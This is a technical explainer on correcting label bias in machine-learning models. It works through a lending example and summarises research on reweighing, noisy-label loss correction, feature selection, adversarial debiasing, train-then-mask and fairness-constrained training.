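Reweighing and massaging equalize the groups' rates whether or not the original difference was an error. Suppose the officers judged everyone correctly, and 60% of group A and 50% of group B would repay. Reweighing moves both rates to 55%. If the lender then approves the best 550 applicants in each group of 1,000, it will refuse 50 people in A who would have repaid and lend to 50 people in B who will default. Massaging would make 100 correct labels wrong.

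The result can also be wrong when the officers were biased and the groups differ as well:

| What the officers did | True rates, A and B | Recorded approvals | After reweighing | After raising B to match A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused 200 people in B | 60%, 60% | 60%, 40% | 50%, 50% | 60%, 60% |
| Judged everyone correctly | 60%, 50% | 60%, 50% | 55%, 55% | 60%, 60% |
| Wrongly refused 100 people in B | 60%, 50% | 60%, 40% | 50%, 50% | 60%, 60% |

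A developer may want equal rates anyway, for policy or legal reasons. Kamiran and Calders give the example of car insurance in the European Union, where the Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that insurers could no longer charge women less than men, even though men had more accidents.

### Jiang and Nachum's iterative weights

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, derive weights from an explicit assumption about how the bias arose. They assume that the true labels satisfy some measure of fairness, such as demographic parity, and that the people who assigned the recorded labels tried to be accurate but were somewhat biased. Specifically, they assume that the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as any labels with that amount of bias can be, by a standard measure of distance between probabilities.

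From this they prove that training on suitably weighted records is equivalent to training on the true labels, though with a somewhat different mix of people. They find the weights by repetition:

1. Train a model and compare each group's rate of favourable predictions with the overall rate.
2. If a group's rate is too low, give its positive examples more weight and its negative examples less. If the rate is too high, do the opposite.
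3. Retrain the model and repeat.

Unlike ordinary reweighing, this method adjusts the weights in response to the gap in the model's predictions, so it can continue until the gap closes. In the lending example, it stops when an approval in B counts 1.5 times as much as a refusal in B, and a refusal in A counts 1.5 times as much as an approval in A. These are the same ratios as in reweighing, and the model again scores everyone at 50%. The assumption spreads the bias over both groups, as if the officers had been too generous to A as well as too harsh on B.

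On five standard data sets, the method often left a smaller gap than the other methods tested. Jiang and Nachum measured accuracy against the recorded labels, so the loss of accuracy is hard to interpret. On data about crime in US communities, the gap in favourable predictions fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while the error rate rose from 11.6% to 30.1%.

They also ran one experiment on images of handwritten digits, where the true labels were known. They changed the labels of a random 20% of the training examples to "2". A model trained on these labels identified 88.2% of the test images correctly. Training with iterative weights raised this to 96.2%, close to the 97.9% of a model trained on the correct labels. But the researchers had set the method to expect that 10% of the digits would be twos, and a lender would rarely know the equivalent figure, the true repayment rate, in advance.

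### Correcting for a known error rate

If the lender knows how often the officers were wrong, it doesn't have to assume that the groups are equal. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, change the loss, which is the penalty that training tries to minimise. Let e be the share of true positives with a negative label, and d the share of true negatives with a positive label. Let L(1) be the ordinary penalty if a person's label is positive and L(0) the penalty if it is negative. The corrected penalties are

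for a positive label: [(1 − d) × L(1) − e × L(0)] / (1 − e − d)

for a negative label: [(1 − e) × L(0) − d × L(1)] / (1 − e − d)

*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) uses separate values of e and d for each group. For group A, both are zero, so nothing changes. For group B, e is one third and d is zero. Each refusal in B still counts as one negative, but each approval counts as 1.5 positives and minus 0.5 negatives. The 400 approvals therefore add 600 positives and remove 200 of the 600 negatives, which leaves the true totals of 600 positives and 400 negatives.

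The correction works on average, without identifying which refusals were wrong. Of every three creditworthy people in B, two were approved and one was refused. The two approvals contribute 1.5 × L(1) − 0.5 × L(0) each, and the refusal contributes L(0). The total is 3 × L(1), the same as for three correct labels. In the savings club example, the corrected model predicts repayment rates of 70% for members and 56.7% for everyone else, which are the true rates.

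This depends on the errors being random among creditworthy people in the same group. Suppose all 200 wrongful refusals had fallen on club members. The correction would still produce 600 positives in group B, but members would score 45% and everyone else 65%, so the lender would again prefer the wrong people. Parikh and colleagues similarly say that methods designed for random label errors fail when the errors depend on what is being labelled.

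### When the error rate is wrong

A wrong guess carries straight through to the scores. The estimated repayment rate in group B is the recorded 40% divided by 1 − e:

| Guessed share of creditworthy people in B whom the officers refused | What each approval in B counts as | Estimated repayment rate in B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 positive | 40% |
| 20% | 1.25 positives, −0.25 negatives | 50% |
| One third (correct) | 1.5 positives, −0.5 negatives | 60% |
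| 50% | 2 positives, −1 negative | 80% |
| 60% | 2.5 positives, −1.5 negatives | 100% |

With postcode and school as inputs, a guess of 20% would leave an inherited gap of 5.3 points. A guess of 50% would produce a gap of 10.6 points in favour of group B, as large as the original gap. Guessing too high does more damage than guessing too low by the same amount, because the divisor gets smaller.

Wang and colleagues estimate the error rates from the biased data. They train a model on the recorded labels and then count how many people in each group have a negative label but score at least as high as a typical person with a positive one. The method works only if the inputs predict the true outcome well. Postcode and school do not, so the lender could not use it to estimate the officers' error rate.

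To test the corrected loss, Wang and colleagues flipped training labels at different rates in each group and left the test labels unchanged. In the Adult data, for example, they flipped 15% of positive labels and 45% of negative labels for women, and 55% and 35% for men. They trained every model to satisfy equalized odds, and for the corrected models they also adjusted that requirement for the label errors. The table shows the largest difference between groups in true or false positive rates, followed by accuracy.

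| Data | No correction | Corrected with the true error rates | Corrected with estimated error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 2 groups | 8.4 points, 76.1% | 1.5 points, 81.2% | 1.4 points, 76.0% |
| COMPAS arrests, 2 groups | 3.0 points, 60.7% | 0.5 points, 61.7% | 0.4 points, 62.3% |
| COMPAS arrests, 4 groups | 12.9 points, 53.7% | 0.9 points, 65.7% | 2.5 points, 58.8% |
| COMPAS violent crime, 4 groups | 7.2 points, 52.2% | 4.8 points, 53.1% | 7.8 points, 55.4% |
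| German credit, 2 groups | 2.7 points, 70.5% | 11.8 points, 68.5% | 11.1 points, 71.5% |
| Law school, 2 groups | 2.7 points, 90.2% | 0.4 points, 90.3% | 2.0 points, 89.9% |

The correction usually helped, but in the German credit data it made the gap about four times as large. Wang and colleagues suggest that the data set, with only 1,000 people, is too small. This is plausible because large positive and negative weights magnify chance differences between records. A second method in the paper, which needs only the sum of the two error rates for each group, reduced the German gap to zero with an accuracy of 70.0%. But about 70% of the people in the data are good credit risks, so a model that approved everyone would do equally well.

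The researchers also tried the correction on the Adult data without flipping any labels. The estimated error rates were still not zero, and the correction lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 77.0% and widened the gap from 0.5 to 3.5 points. The researchers warn that correcting already accurate labels may increase inequality.

### Writing down how the bias arose

Real records may have several faults at once, and a single error rate can't describe them all. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) lets a developer write the suspected faults as rules with probabilities in the programming language ProbLog. For the lender, the program would combine a neural network that estimates whether an applicant would repay with a rule that officers refuse a third of creditworthy applicants in group B.

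During training, the program combines the two to predict the recorded label. If the network gives someone in B a 60% chance of repaying, the program predicts a 40% chance of approval. Training adjusts the network until the program's predictions match the officers' decisions, so the network learns the 60%. The lender then uses the network without the rule.

The developer can add rules for random mistakes, wrongful approvals or inaccurate features. For example, the feature "days worked in the past three years" understates the job stability of women who took maternity leave. A rule can give the probability that the recorded value is wrong, and the program then averages the model's predictions over the possible true values.

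Adriaensen and colleagues scored their models on clean labels. In simulated data where the groups really differed, massaging wrongly pushed the difference towards zero, while their method, given the correct bias rate, kept the difference and removed only the bias. When they fixed the true bias rate at 30% and varied the rate set in the program, results were best at 30% and only slightly worse at nearby values.

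A more realistic test used records of 856 students. The data set's creators had primed human annotators to be biased against boys and had them predict whether each student would pass an exam. The actual exam results served as the true labels. Models trained on the annotators' predictions with a rule for the bias agreed better with the exam results than models trained with massaging or adjusted afterwards to equalise rates. The ranking reversed when the models were tested against the annotators' predictions, so a developer with only those biased labels would have picked the wrong method.

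The researchers used the exam results to set the bias rates. A lender could not do this for all its applicants, but a small audit may be enough. The researchers calculate that estimating one error rate to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 184 people from the disadvantaged group whose true label is positive. The lender would have to check about 307 applicants from group B to find that many. An error of 10 points could still put the estimated repayment rate anywhere from 52% to 71%. Adriaensen and colleagues don't try to learn the bias rates and the model together from biased labels alone, because many combinations of the two fit such data equally well.

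A simpler rule can also work better than a more complete one. In the student data, a program that ignored wrongful passes did better than one that included them, perhaps because only 67 girls and 82 boys had actually failed, too few for a reliable estimate.

### Adding more people from a mislabelled group

Collecting more records from a disadvantaged group can make the scores worse if the same people assign the labels. Suppose the lender adds 1,000 applicants from group B, and the officers again approve only 40% of them. With postcode and school as inputs, group B's average score falls from 44.7% to 43.2%, and group A's from 55.3% to 53.5%. Both averages move further from the true rate of 60%. Reweighing the larger data set would bring both to 46.7%, which is lower than reweighing the original data set would give. This is because reweighing pulls both averages towards the overall approval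 rate, which the new records reduce. Synthetic records would have the same effect if the lender generated them with the officers' approval rates.

If the lender left group B out of training, the model would learn only from the correct labels in A and give everyone 60%. Ceccon and colleagues likewise found that leaving out a mislabelled group sometimes reduced the gap. But leaving B out works here only because both groups repay at the same rate and the inputs mean the same for each. Nobody in group A belongs to a savings club, so a model trained on A alone could not learn that membership predicts repayment.

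Parikh and colleagues work with images in which they distrust the outlines for one group. They exclude from training only a band around the edge of each of those outlines, where mistakes are most likely, and keep the interior. A lender could similarly keep group B's approvals and clear refusals and leave out the doubtful refusals, but it would first need evidence of which refusals were doubtful.

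## Limiting what the model can see

A lender that can't correct biased labels can still limit how much of the bias the model learns by changing its inputs. When labels are biased, removing inputs can help a model predict the true outcome more accurately, although deleting postcode alone did little in the lending example. Choosing which inputs to remove is hard because it depends on how each one relates to the true outcome, which the data usually don't include.

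### When fewer inputs give better predictions

Developers often give a model every input they have, on the theory that a useless one does no harm. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that this can fail when labels are biased. Let X be the inputs the developer will keep and Z the one in doubt. Let Y be the true outcome and Y′ the recorded label. The model with Z gives the score s(X, Z) = E[Y′ | X, Z], and the model without it gives E[Y′ | X]. If both are tested on the true outcome, the average squared error with Z minus the average squared error without Z equals

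(average variance of Y′ given X − average variance of Y′ given X and Z) − 2 × average covariance of s(X, Z) and Y given X

The bracket is how much Z improves predictions of the recorded label, and it can't be negative. The covariance is positive if, among people with the same other inputs, those with higher scores from the fuller model also tend to have higher true outcomes. If the covariance is zero or negative, adding Z cannot help, and it does harm if it changes the scores at all.

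When each unit of Z changes the score by a fixed amount, the result depends on Z's covariance with the recorded label and with the true outcome, among people who are alike on the other inputs. The developer should drop Z if the two covariances have opposite signs, or if Z's covariance with the true outcome is zero. More generally, rearranging the expression shows that dropping Z reduces the error whenever its covariance with the true outcome is less than half its covariance with the label.

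In the lending example, neither postcode nor school has any link to repayment, so the lender should drop both. The true repayment rate is 60% for every combination of the two. The model's scores differ from that rate by 12.4 percentage points (root mean square) when it uses both inputs, 11.7 when it uses only school, and 10 when it uses neither. Savings club membership, whose effect the model learned backwards, also meets the condition for dropping an input.

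The argument holds only if the labels have a systematic error. If they differ from the true outcome only by random noise unrelated to the inputs, the usual advice applies, and extra information does not make the best predictions worse.

### Neighbourhood and arrest

Uneven policing can easily make the sign condition hold, even for an input that predicts the label well. Suppose police make an arrest for 40% of offences in one neighbourhood and 10% in another, and people with criminal records commit an average of ten offences a year in both. Two people, one from each neighbourhood, each had two arrests last year. The one in the heavily policed neighbourhood committed five offences, and the other committed 20. If both move halfway back to the average, they will commit 7.5 and 15 offences next year, leading to 3 and 1.5 arrests respectively.

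A model trained on arrests, with neighbourhood as an input, will rate the first person as twice as risky as the second. This is correct for arrests, but the second person is more likely to offend. Without neighbourhood, the model gives both people the same score, which is still wrong for offences, but by less.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues analyse a more general version, in which neighbourhood affects arrests and may also affect behaviour. They measure all effects in standard deviations and set the others to 0.4 in their simulation. Under their formulas, the two links have opposite signs until neighbourhood's effect on behaviour reaches about 0.09. Leaving neighbourhood out improves predictions of behaviour until that effect reaches about 0.38, so the model can predict better without neighbourhood even if neighbourhood has a moderate effect on crime.

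The researchers also used records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large US county. One model predicted rearrest from age and past arrests, and another also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Nobody knows who reoffended without being caught, so the researchers simulated offending under a range of assumptions. The model without the policing data predicted offending better when people from heavily policed areas were assumed to offend less than others of the same age and record. Adding the policing data improved predictions when those people were assumed to offend more, by a large enough margin. The experiment cannot determine which assumption is true of the county.

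### The hospital data with fewer features

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict future medical costs, as the hospital algorithm did. They used a synthetic version of the hospital algorithm's patient data, which the original researchers had released to protect privacy. One model used 150 features, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic information such as race, sex and age. To compare the models on a measured outcome, they counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases in the following year.

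The smaller model found more of these high-need patients and enrolled more Black patients at every programme size tested, even though both models learned from the same biased label. Past costs help predict future costs partly because they reflect how much care a person can get, so removing them made the model rely more on illness.

The researchers removed the two kinds of information together, so the result does not show how much each contributed. A hospital that has records of chronic diseases for all its patients would usually do better to use those records as the label than to predict costs from fewer features.

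### Choosing features without the true outcome

A developer can calculate from the data how an input relates to the recorded label, but not how it relates to the true outcome. If the true outcome were available for everyone, the developer would have little reason to train on anything else. Applying the theorem therefore requires other evidence about how the input relates to the true outcome.

An audited sample can show whether removing a feature improves the model's predictions, even if the sample is too small to train a model. The lender could train one model with postcode and one without it on all 2,000 of the officers' decisions, then see which better predicts repayment among the audited applicants.

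Without an audit, a developer can simulate the true outcome under several plausible assumptions, as in the county data, and check whether the same set of features performs best under most of them. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also advise particular caution about features with no direct bearing on the risk, because these often add little to predictions of the true outcome and may make them worse.

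### An experiment with biased admissions scores

Isley and colleagues turned this idea into a method for choosing inputs and compared it with several ways of hiding gender. They used the 1,112 applications to a master's programme described earlier and treated the admissions officers' scores as the true outcome. They created biased labels by adding an average of b points to men's scores and subtracting an average of b points from women's, with some random variation. They varied b from 0 to 2.5, so the largest bias shifted men's scores by an average of 5 points relative to women's, on a scale from 4 to 20. For each value of b, they trained models on the biased labels, admitted the 20% of applicants with the highest predictions, and judged the result by the officers' original scores.

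The basic model used text embeddings, which predicted gender with an AUC of 99.6% (guessing gives 50%). By the rule for inherited gaps, the largest injected bias should have made the male version of an application score about 3.9 points higher than the female version, and the measured differences broadly followed the rule. The share of women in the admitted class fell to almost zero, and the average quality of the class fell as less qualified men replaced more qualified women.

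The researchers tried three ways to remove gender from the embeddings or the predictions:

- **Orthogonalization** adjusts the embeddings so that none of the numbers is correlated with gender.
- **Redaction** removes names, pronouns and other cues from the documents before the computer summarises them.
- **Averaging over gender**, which economists call marginalization, scores a male and a female version of each application and takes a weighted average.

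For their own method, the researchers worked with admissions staff to list 396 criteria that the staff considered important, such as grades in particular courses, years of work experience and the strength of recommendations. A language model then scored every application on each criterion, and the prediction model used those scores instead of the embeddings. These scores predicted gender with an AUC of only 61.7%.

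| Inputs | Advantage from male cues | Students admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Text embeddings | Grows with the injected bias | Almost no women at the largest bias, and falling quality |
| Orthogonalized embeddings | Moderate | Lower quality than with the criteria |
| Embeddings of redacted documents | None, by design | Less balanced and lower quality than with the criteria |
| Average of male and female versions | None, by design | Better than most of the other repairs, but far fewer women than with the criteria |
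| 396 criteria | Almost none | The most balanced and highest-quality classes |

Redaction shows why an auditor shouldn't rely on changing names and pronouns to test a model. A model that never sees those cues is certain to pass, but it could still learn to give women lower scores, because embeddings of the redacted documents predicted gender with an AUC of 81.3%. As described earlier, averaging penalised women even when the labels had no injected bias.

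Using only the criteria worked well for the reason given in the theorem. Once a model has the facts on which officers base their scores, the embeddings add almost nothing about an applicant's quality, but they help predict a label that favours men. As the injected bias grew, models with embeddings predicted the biased labels more accurately than the criteria did, and the original scores less accurately. Using the embeddings and the criteria together brought the bias back. A developer who chose the model most accurate on the biased labels would have picked a worse one.

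### How far the admissions result goes

The comparison favours the criteria because the researchers built them from the officers' own scoring guide, revised them when early predictions differed sharply from the officers' judgement, and then used the officers' scores to measure quality. A separate test partly addresses this problem. For students who enrolled in 2024, the researchers replaced the officers' scores with first-year grades in core quantitative courses, added bias to those grades, and again found that the criteria selected students with higher true grades than the embeddings did. In the main experiment, the criteria were competitive on applicants' past grades and standardised test scores but not always the best method.

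The pattern also held for other kinds of model, another set of embeddings, and bias by race among US applicants. Race could be predicted from the embeddings with an AUC of 91.9%. When a random tenth of the features was used alongside and within the criteria, the advantage from male cues stayed near zero but the class was of lower quality. A short list may therefore keep gender out of a model but still miss much of what makes a good student.

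The most serious limit is that biased labels can distort the weight a model gives to a legitimate criterion. To test this, Isley and colleagues gave extra points to applicants who had majored in business, economics or engineering, most of whom were men, and penalised everyone else. The model with the criteria still gave applicants almost no advantage for male cues, and it admitted more women than the model with embeddings. But it learned to overvalue the favoured subjects, because undergraduate major was one of its criteria. As the injected bias grew, the class it admitted eventually became weaker than the one admitted by the model with embeddings.

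Building the list also takes time and expertise, and the staff who help write it may include a criterion because they share the prejudice that biased the labels. The researchers tested only one master's programme. They point out that leaving out group membership can be a mistake when membership is relevant, as in some medical predictions.

### Why hiding the group pushes towards equal rates

Orthogonalization aims to represent each person without any information about their group. If it succeeds completely, any decision based on that representation must favour members of each group at the same rate, so the method implicitly imposes demographic parity. Suppose half of the applicants are women, but women make up 60% of the strongest fifth. A programme that admits a fifth of its applicants using a fully gender-free representation will admit about 50% women, whatever the rest of the model does.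 Isley and colleagues think this explains the weaker classes in their experiment. They add that such balancing may be illegal in the United States.

Removing a feature's correlation with group also doesn't necessarily remove all the information it contains about group. Suppose the lender codes postcode as 1 if it is typical of group B and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.2 in group A and 0.8 in group B, so the lender subtracts each group's average from its members' values. The adjusted values have no correlation with group, and a linear model trained on them would give everyone 50%. But members of A now have a value of −0.2 or 0.8, and members of B have −0.8 or 0.2. A decision tree could use these four values to identify everyone's group, and the gap in scores would rise to the full 20 points, from 10.6 before the adjustment.

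### Training against an adversary

A more flexible approach is to train a second model, called an adversary, to predict each person's group. In the usual form, which *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) describes, one network transforms the inputs so that a predictor can still estimate the label but the adversary cannot predict the group.

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, applied the adversary to the predictor's output instead. Let P be the gradient of the prediction error, meaning the direction in which changes to the predictor's weights increase that error fastest, and let Q be the same for the adversary's error. At each step, training moves the weights in the direction opposite to

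P − (the part of P that lies along Q) − α × Q

The first term makes the predictions more accurate. The second cancels any part of that improvement that would also affect the adversary. The third makes the adversary's task harder, and the developer sets α to control how strongly it does so.

The measure of fairness depends on what the adversary receives. If it receives only the score, the predictor can prevent it from predicting group only by making scores independent of group, which is demographic parity. If it also receives each person's label, the predictor may give the groups different scores as long as the labels account for the difference, which is equalized odds. For equal opportunity, the developer trains the adversary only on people with a positive label. The last two measures use the recorded labels, so biased labels affect them as well as the predictions.

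A small simulation in the paper shows how the predictor reaches demographic parity. The predictor receives a person's group r, which is 0 or 1, and a measurement u, which averages one point higher in group 1. Ordinary training produces a score of roughly 0.7u + 0.7r, which a final step converts into a probability. Training against the adversary instead produces a score of roughly 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. This subtracts 0.6 from everyone in group 1, which offsets the amount that their higher average on u adds to the score. Two people with the same measurement but different groups therefore get different scores. The groups in this simulation do differ in the quality that u measures, so the correction removes a real difference.

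Zhang and colleagues also tried to achieve equalized odds for men and women in the Adult census data:

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low earners wrongly rated as high earners | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| High earners missed | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

The remaining differences between men and women were not statistically significant, and overall accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%. But the gap in missed high earners closed because the model missed more high-earning men, and high-earning women gained almost nothing.

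Training was also unstable. At first, models intended to satisfy equalized odds often ended up closer to demographic parity. Increasing α gradually while making each step smaller helped, but Zhang and colleagues describe the method as hard to get right.

An adversary's failure during training is poor evidence that the information has been removed. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained text classifiers until the adversary did no better than chance at predicting characteristics of the writer. A new classifier trained on the same representations then predicted those characteristics substantially better than chance. This happened across several tasks, data sets and characteristics, and they advise against relying on adversarial training to remove sensitive information. A developer who uses the method should at least test the representations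 with a new classifier, and preferably with several of different types.

### Training with the group, then masking it

A model without the protected attribute may use other inputs to stand in for it. Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2019), in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, propose keeping the attribute during training and neutralising it afterwards, a method they call train-then-mask:

1. Train the most accurate model possible with all the inputs, including the protected attribute.
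2. When scoring people, give everyone the same value for that attribute, as if they all belonged to one group.
3. Add a constant to all the scores, chosen to make decisions as accurate as possible on a validation set.

The first step lets the model use group membership itself to account for differences between groups, so training is less likely to adjust the weights on other inputs to capture those differences. The second stops a person's group from affecting their score directly. The lender would need to know applicants' groups to train the model, but not to score people with it.

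The savings club example shows the advantage of including each applicant's group in training. The model learns that club membership is a good sign, and it still ranks club members first when the lender enters everyone as belonging to group B. A lender with money for 500 loans would therefore give them all to club members, as it would with a model trained on true outcomes.

This works because the officers were equally harsh on creditworthy members and non-members. If all 200 people wrongly refused had been club members, the officers would have approved 30% of members and 50% of everyone else in B, and masking would have preserved the wrong order. The method corrects labels that are unfair between groups but relies on them within each group. Ghili and colleagues build this reliance into their definition of "latent discrimination", which occurs when a model ranks two members of the same group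 in the opposite order from the most accurate model.

They also assume that the protected attribute doesn't change how the other inputs rank people. A standard logistic regression meets this assumption. But if an input is a good sign in one group and a bad sign in another, no single ranking is right for both, and the result depends on which group the developer chooses for the mask. Masking can also discard useful information if group membership stands in for a relevant factor missing from the data, much as averaging over gender did in the admissions experiment.

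Unlike methods that equalise rates, train-then-mask can help a group that faces discrimination but still does better overall. In an example from Ghili and colleagues, a college admits three of four applicants from the protected group and two of four from the other group. Two applicants have the same test score and extracurricular record, but the college admits only the one outside the protected group. Equalising admission rates would reduce the protected group's lead, even though the college already holds its members to a higher standard.

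With linear models on three standard data sets, the method reduced the gap in favourable predictions more than deleting the attribute did. All figures are in percentage points:

| Data and protected attribute | All inputs | Attribute deleted | Train-then-mask | Massaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sex) | 17.0 | 16.3 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| German credit (age) | 26 | 23 | 19 | 20 |
| COMPAS (race) | 35 | 22 | 20 | 23 |

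Train-then-mask's accuracy on the recorded labels was within one point of that of the model with all inputs. Massaging left a smaller gap in the Adult data but lowered accuracy there by 1.8 points. With neural networks, which can combine the attribute with other inputs in complicated ways, train-then-mask still reduced the gaps but no longer prevented reversals in how people from the same group were ranked. In the German data it reversed 26% of same-group pairs, compared with 33% when the researchers deleted the attribute. These data sets have no separate record of the true outcome, so the experiments cannot show whether the new rankings were closer to the truth.

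### Adjusting a proxy

If an input is useful but reveals a person's group, a developer may be able to change its values instead of removing it. For example, a long credit history suggests that an applicant is older. A lender could cap the recorded length at a value that many younger applicants also reach. This would hide the most revealing values and keep some of the information about risk.

Sharma generalises this with a second model, a "feature adjuster", that uses the other inputs to calculate a correction to each applicant's value for the proxy. The adjuster learns to lower the largest share of group members found in any range of the feature's values while keeping the corrections small, and a setting controls the balance between these two goals. It requires data on applicants' groups only during training.

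Sharma tested the method on simulated data with proxies that were also strong predictors. Keeping the original feature gave the model an AUC 0.042 to 0.051 higher than deleting it. The adjusted versions kept 68% to 90% of that gain, and all of them passed the proxy test.

The gain was smaller in census data from California, where the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000. Including education raised AUC by only 0.01. About 12% of people belonged to the category "some other race alone", but the share was 29% among those without a high-school diploma. At one setting, the adjuster reduced the largest share from 29% to 16% and kept about 77% of the gain in AUC. This was clearly better than adding random noise to the feature, which removed the whole gain when the largest share was reduced to about 20%.

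Sharma's employer, the lender Upstart, funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods, so it has a commercial interest in an alternative to deleting features. The paper does not claim that an adjusted feature would satisfy anti-discrimination law. The method handles one feature at a time, so it can miss combinations such as postcode and school.

Keeping a proxy's predictive power is useful only if the proxy predicts the right thing. In the census data, the label was people's reported income. In the lending example, the label was the officers' decisions, which postcode predicts only because it reveals an applicant's group. Any predictive power that survived the adjustment would therefore be part of the bias the lender was trying to remove.

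## Training the model under a fairness constraint

A developer can also leave the data and inputs alone and change the training goal, so that the algorithm looks for the most accurate model among those that treat the groups alike. But accuracy and most measures of fairness are calculated from the recorded labels. If those labels are biased, only some constraints produce the model that the developer would have trained on true outcomes.

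### The constrained problem

Ordinary training minimises error. A constraint adds a limit, c, on the gap between groups. For demographic parity, the problem is to

minimise error, subject to |approval rate in A − approval rate in B| ≤ c

For equal opportunity, the two rates are those among people with a positive label.

Suppose the lender's records also grade each application as strong or weak. Each group has 750 strong applicants, 70% of whom would repay, and 250 weak ones, 30% of whom would. As before, 600 people in each group would repay, and the officers refused a random third of those in group B. They therefore approved 350 of B's strong applicants and 50 of its weak ones.

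A model trained in the ordinary way on grade and group approves the strong applicants in A, because 70% of them have a positive label. It refuses everyone in B, because even among the strong applicants there, only 46.7% have a positive label. The gap in approval rates is 75 percentage points. With c set to zero, the best model approves the strong applicants in both groups.

Many training algorithms can't handle a strict limit, so developers often use a penalty instead:

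minimise error + λ × gap

The penalty on a gap is λ times its size, and the adversary described in the previous section adds a similar penalty. In the example, approving B's strong applicants raises the error on the officers' labels from 35% to 37.5% and removes a gap of 0.75. This reduces the sum of error and penalty only if λ is above 0.025/0.75, or about 0.033. At 0.03 the penalty has no effect, and at 0.04 it closes the gap completely. A developer who wants a particular gap therefore has to search for the right λ.

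### The reductions method

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, automate this search. Their method works with any algorithm that accepts weighted examples, and it needs to know people's groups only during training. For demographic parity with two groups of equal size, it works like this:

1. Set a charge for approving a member of each group. Both charges start at zero, and they always add up to zero.
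2. Add the charge to the ordinary cost of a mistake. With a charge of 0.1 in A and −0.1 in B, wrongly approving someone in A costs 1.1 instead of 1, and rightly approving someone in A costs 0.1 instead of nothing.
3. Turn the costs into weights. The weight of each record is the difference between the cost of approving that person and the cost of refusing them. A's approvals now count 0.9 and its refusals 1.1, while B's approvals count 1.1 and its refusals 0.9.
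4. Train a model on the weighted records in the usual way.
5. Measure the gap. If A's approval rate is too high, raise the charge in A and lower it in B, then go back to step 2.
6. Stop when neither a different model nor different charges would improve the result by more than a chosen tolerance.

In the example, a charge of 0.1 is enough. It raises the total weight of the 350 approvals among B's strong applicants to 385 and lowers that of the 400 refusals to 360, so the model approves these applicants. For equalized odds, the method uses a separate charge for each combination of group and label.

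The final product is a mixture of all the models trained along the way, and it picks one of them at random for each decision. Randomness is sometimes the only way to meet the limit without treating everyone alike. In the original lending example, where the model sees only postcode and school, a penalty below 0.2 leads it to approve people whose postcode and school are both typical of group A, while a penalty above 0.2 leads it to approve those whose postcode and school are both typical of group B. An even mixture of the two models approves 34% of each group, but it could approve an applicant on one day and refuse the same applicant on another. Approving everyone would also meet the limit, with the same 50% error on the officers' labels. Measured against true outcomes, approving everyone would be correct for 60% of applicants, compared with 47% for the mixture.

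A developer who doesn't want random decisions can train a model with each of a range of penalties for violating the constraint and choose the best model. With two groups and demographic parity, there is only one penalty to vary. With four groups, there are three penalties, or six for equalized odds, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too many to search.

In tests on four data sets, including the Adult census data and COMPAS, the method generally matched or beat reweighing, massaging and separate thresholds. Reweighing often left a substantial gap, but most methods closed much of it with little loss of accuracy. The loss was larger on Dutch census data about who has a prestigious job. Accuracy here means agreement with the recorded labels.

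A model that meets the limit on its training data may not meet it on new applicants. For most kinds of model, the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so it is about twice as large for a group with a quarter as many records.

### Training for the worst-off group

Instead of limiting the gap, a developer can minimise the error of whichever group has the highest error:

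minimise the larger of (error in A, error in B)

A simple way to lower the error for the worst-served group is to train a model, give more weight to the group with the higher error, and repeat. Unlike a constraint on the gap between the groups' errors, this goal never rewards the model for making more mistakes in the better-served group. It suits cases where the labels are right but the model fits one group poorly, such as when that group is under-represented in the training data.

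Worst-group training can backfire when one group's labels are biased. In the lending example, the lowest possible error on the officers' labels is 30% in group A and 40% in group B. The model reaches 40% in B by refusing everyone, and approving B's strong applicants would raise the group's measured error to 45%. Worst-group training would therefore focus on B as the worst-off group and refuse all its applicants, because that best reproduces the officers' decisions.

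### When equal opportunity recovers the right model

*Recovering from Biased Data*, by Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl, asks when a constraint applied to biased data leads to the model that would be best for true outcomes. The data for the advantaged group are correct. The data for the disadvantaged group can go wrong in two ways:

- **Missing records:** some of the group's qualified or unqualified members are absent, at different rates.
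- **Label bias:** some of its qualified members have a negative label.

Both happen at random among people with the same true outcome. The groups also have to be alike in that the best model approves the same share of each, is wrong equally often in each, and makes mistakes that are spread evenly. The strong and weak applications satisfy all these conditions.

Let r be the disadvantaged group's share of the population and η the best model's error rate. Let β₊ and β₋ be the shares of the group's qualified and unqualified members who remain in the data, and let ν be the share of its qualified members with a wrong label. Blum and Stangl prove that training under an equal-opportunity constraint finds the best model if

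(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × [(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × [(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

The first condition means that, on the biased data, the best model has a lower error than refusing everyone. The second means that it also has a lower error than approving everyone. In the lending example, r is 0.5, η is 0.3, ν is one third and no records are missing, so the two expressions are 0.17 and 0.5, and the constraint works.

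The constraint works because it requires the same true positive rate in both groups. As explained earlier, random label errors leave the measured true positive rate correct, so the best model satisfies the constraint, approving 87.5% of people with a positive label in each group. A model that refused everyone in B would also have to refuse everyone in A, causing many errors on A's correct labels. The effect grows with the size of group A. If the disadvantaged group B makes up at most a quarter of the population, the conditions hold for any error rate below one third, however severe the bias.

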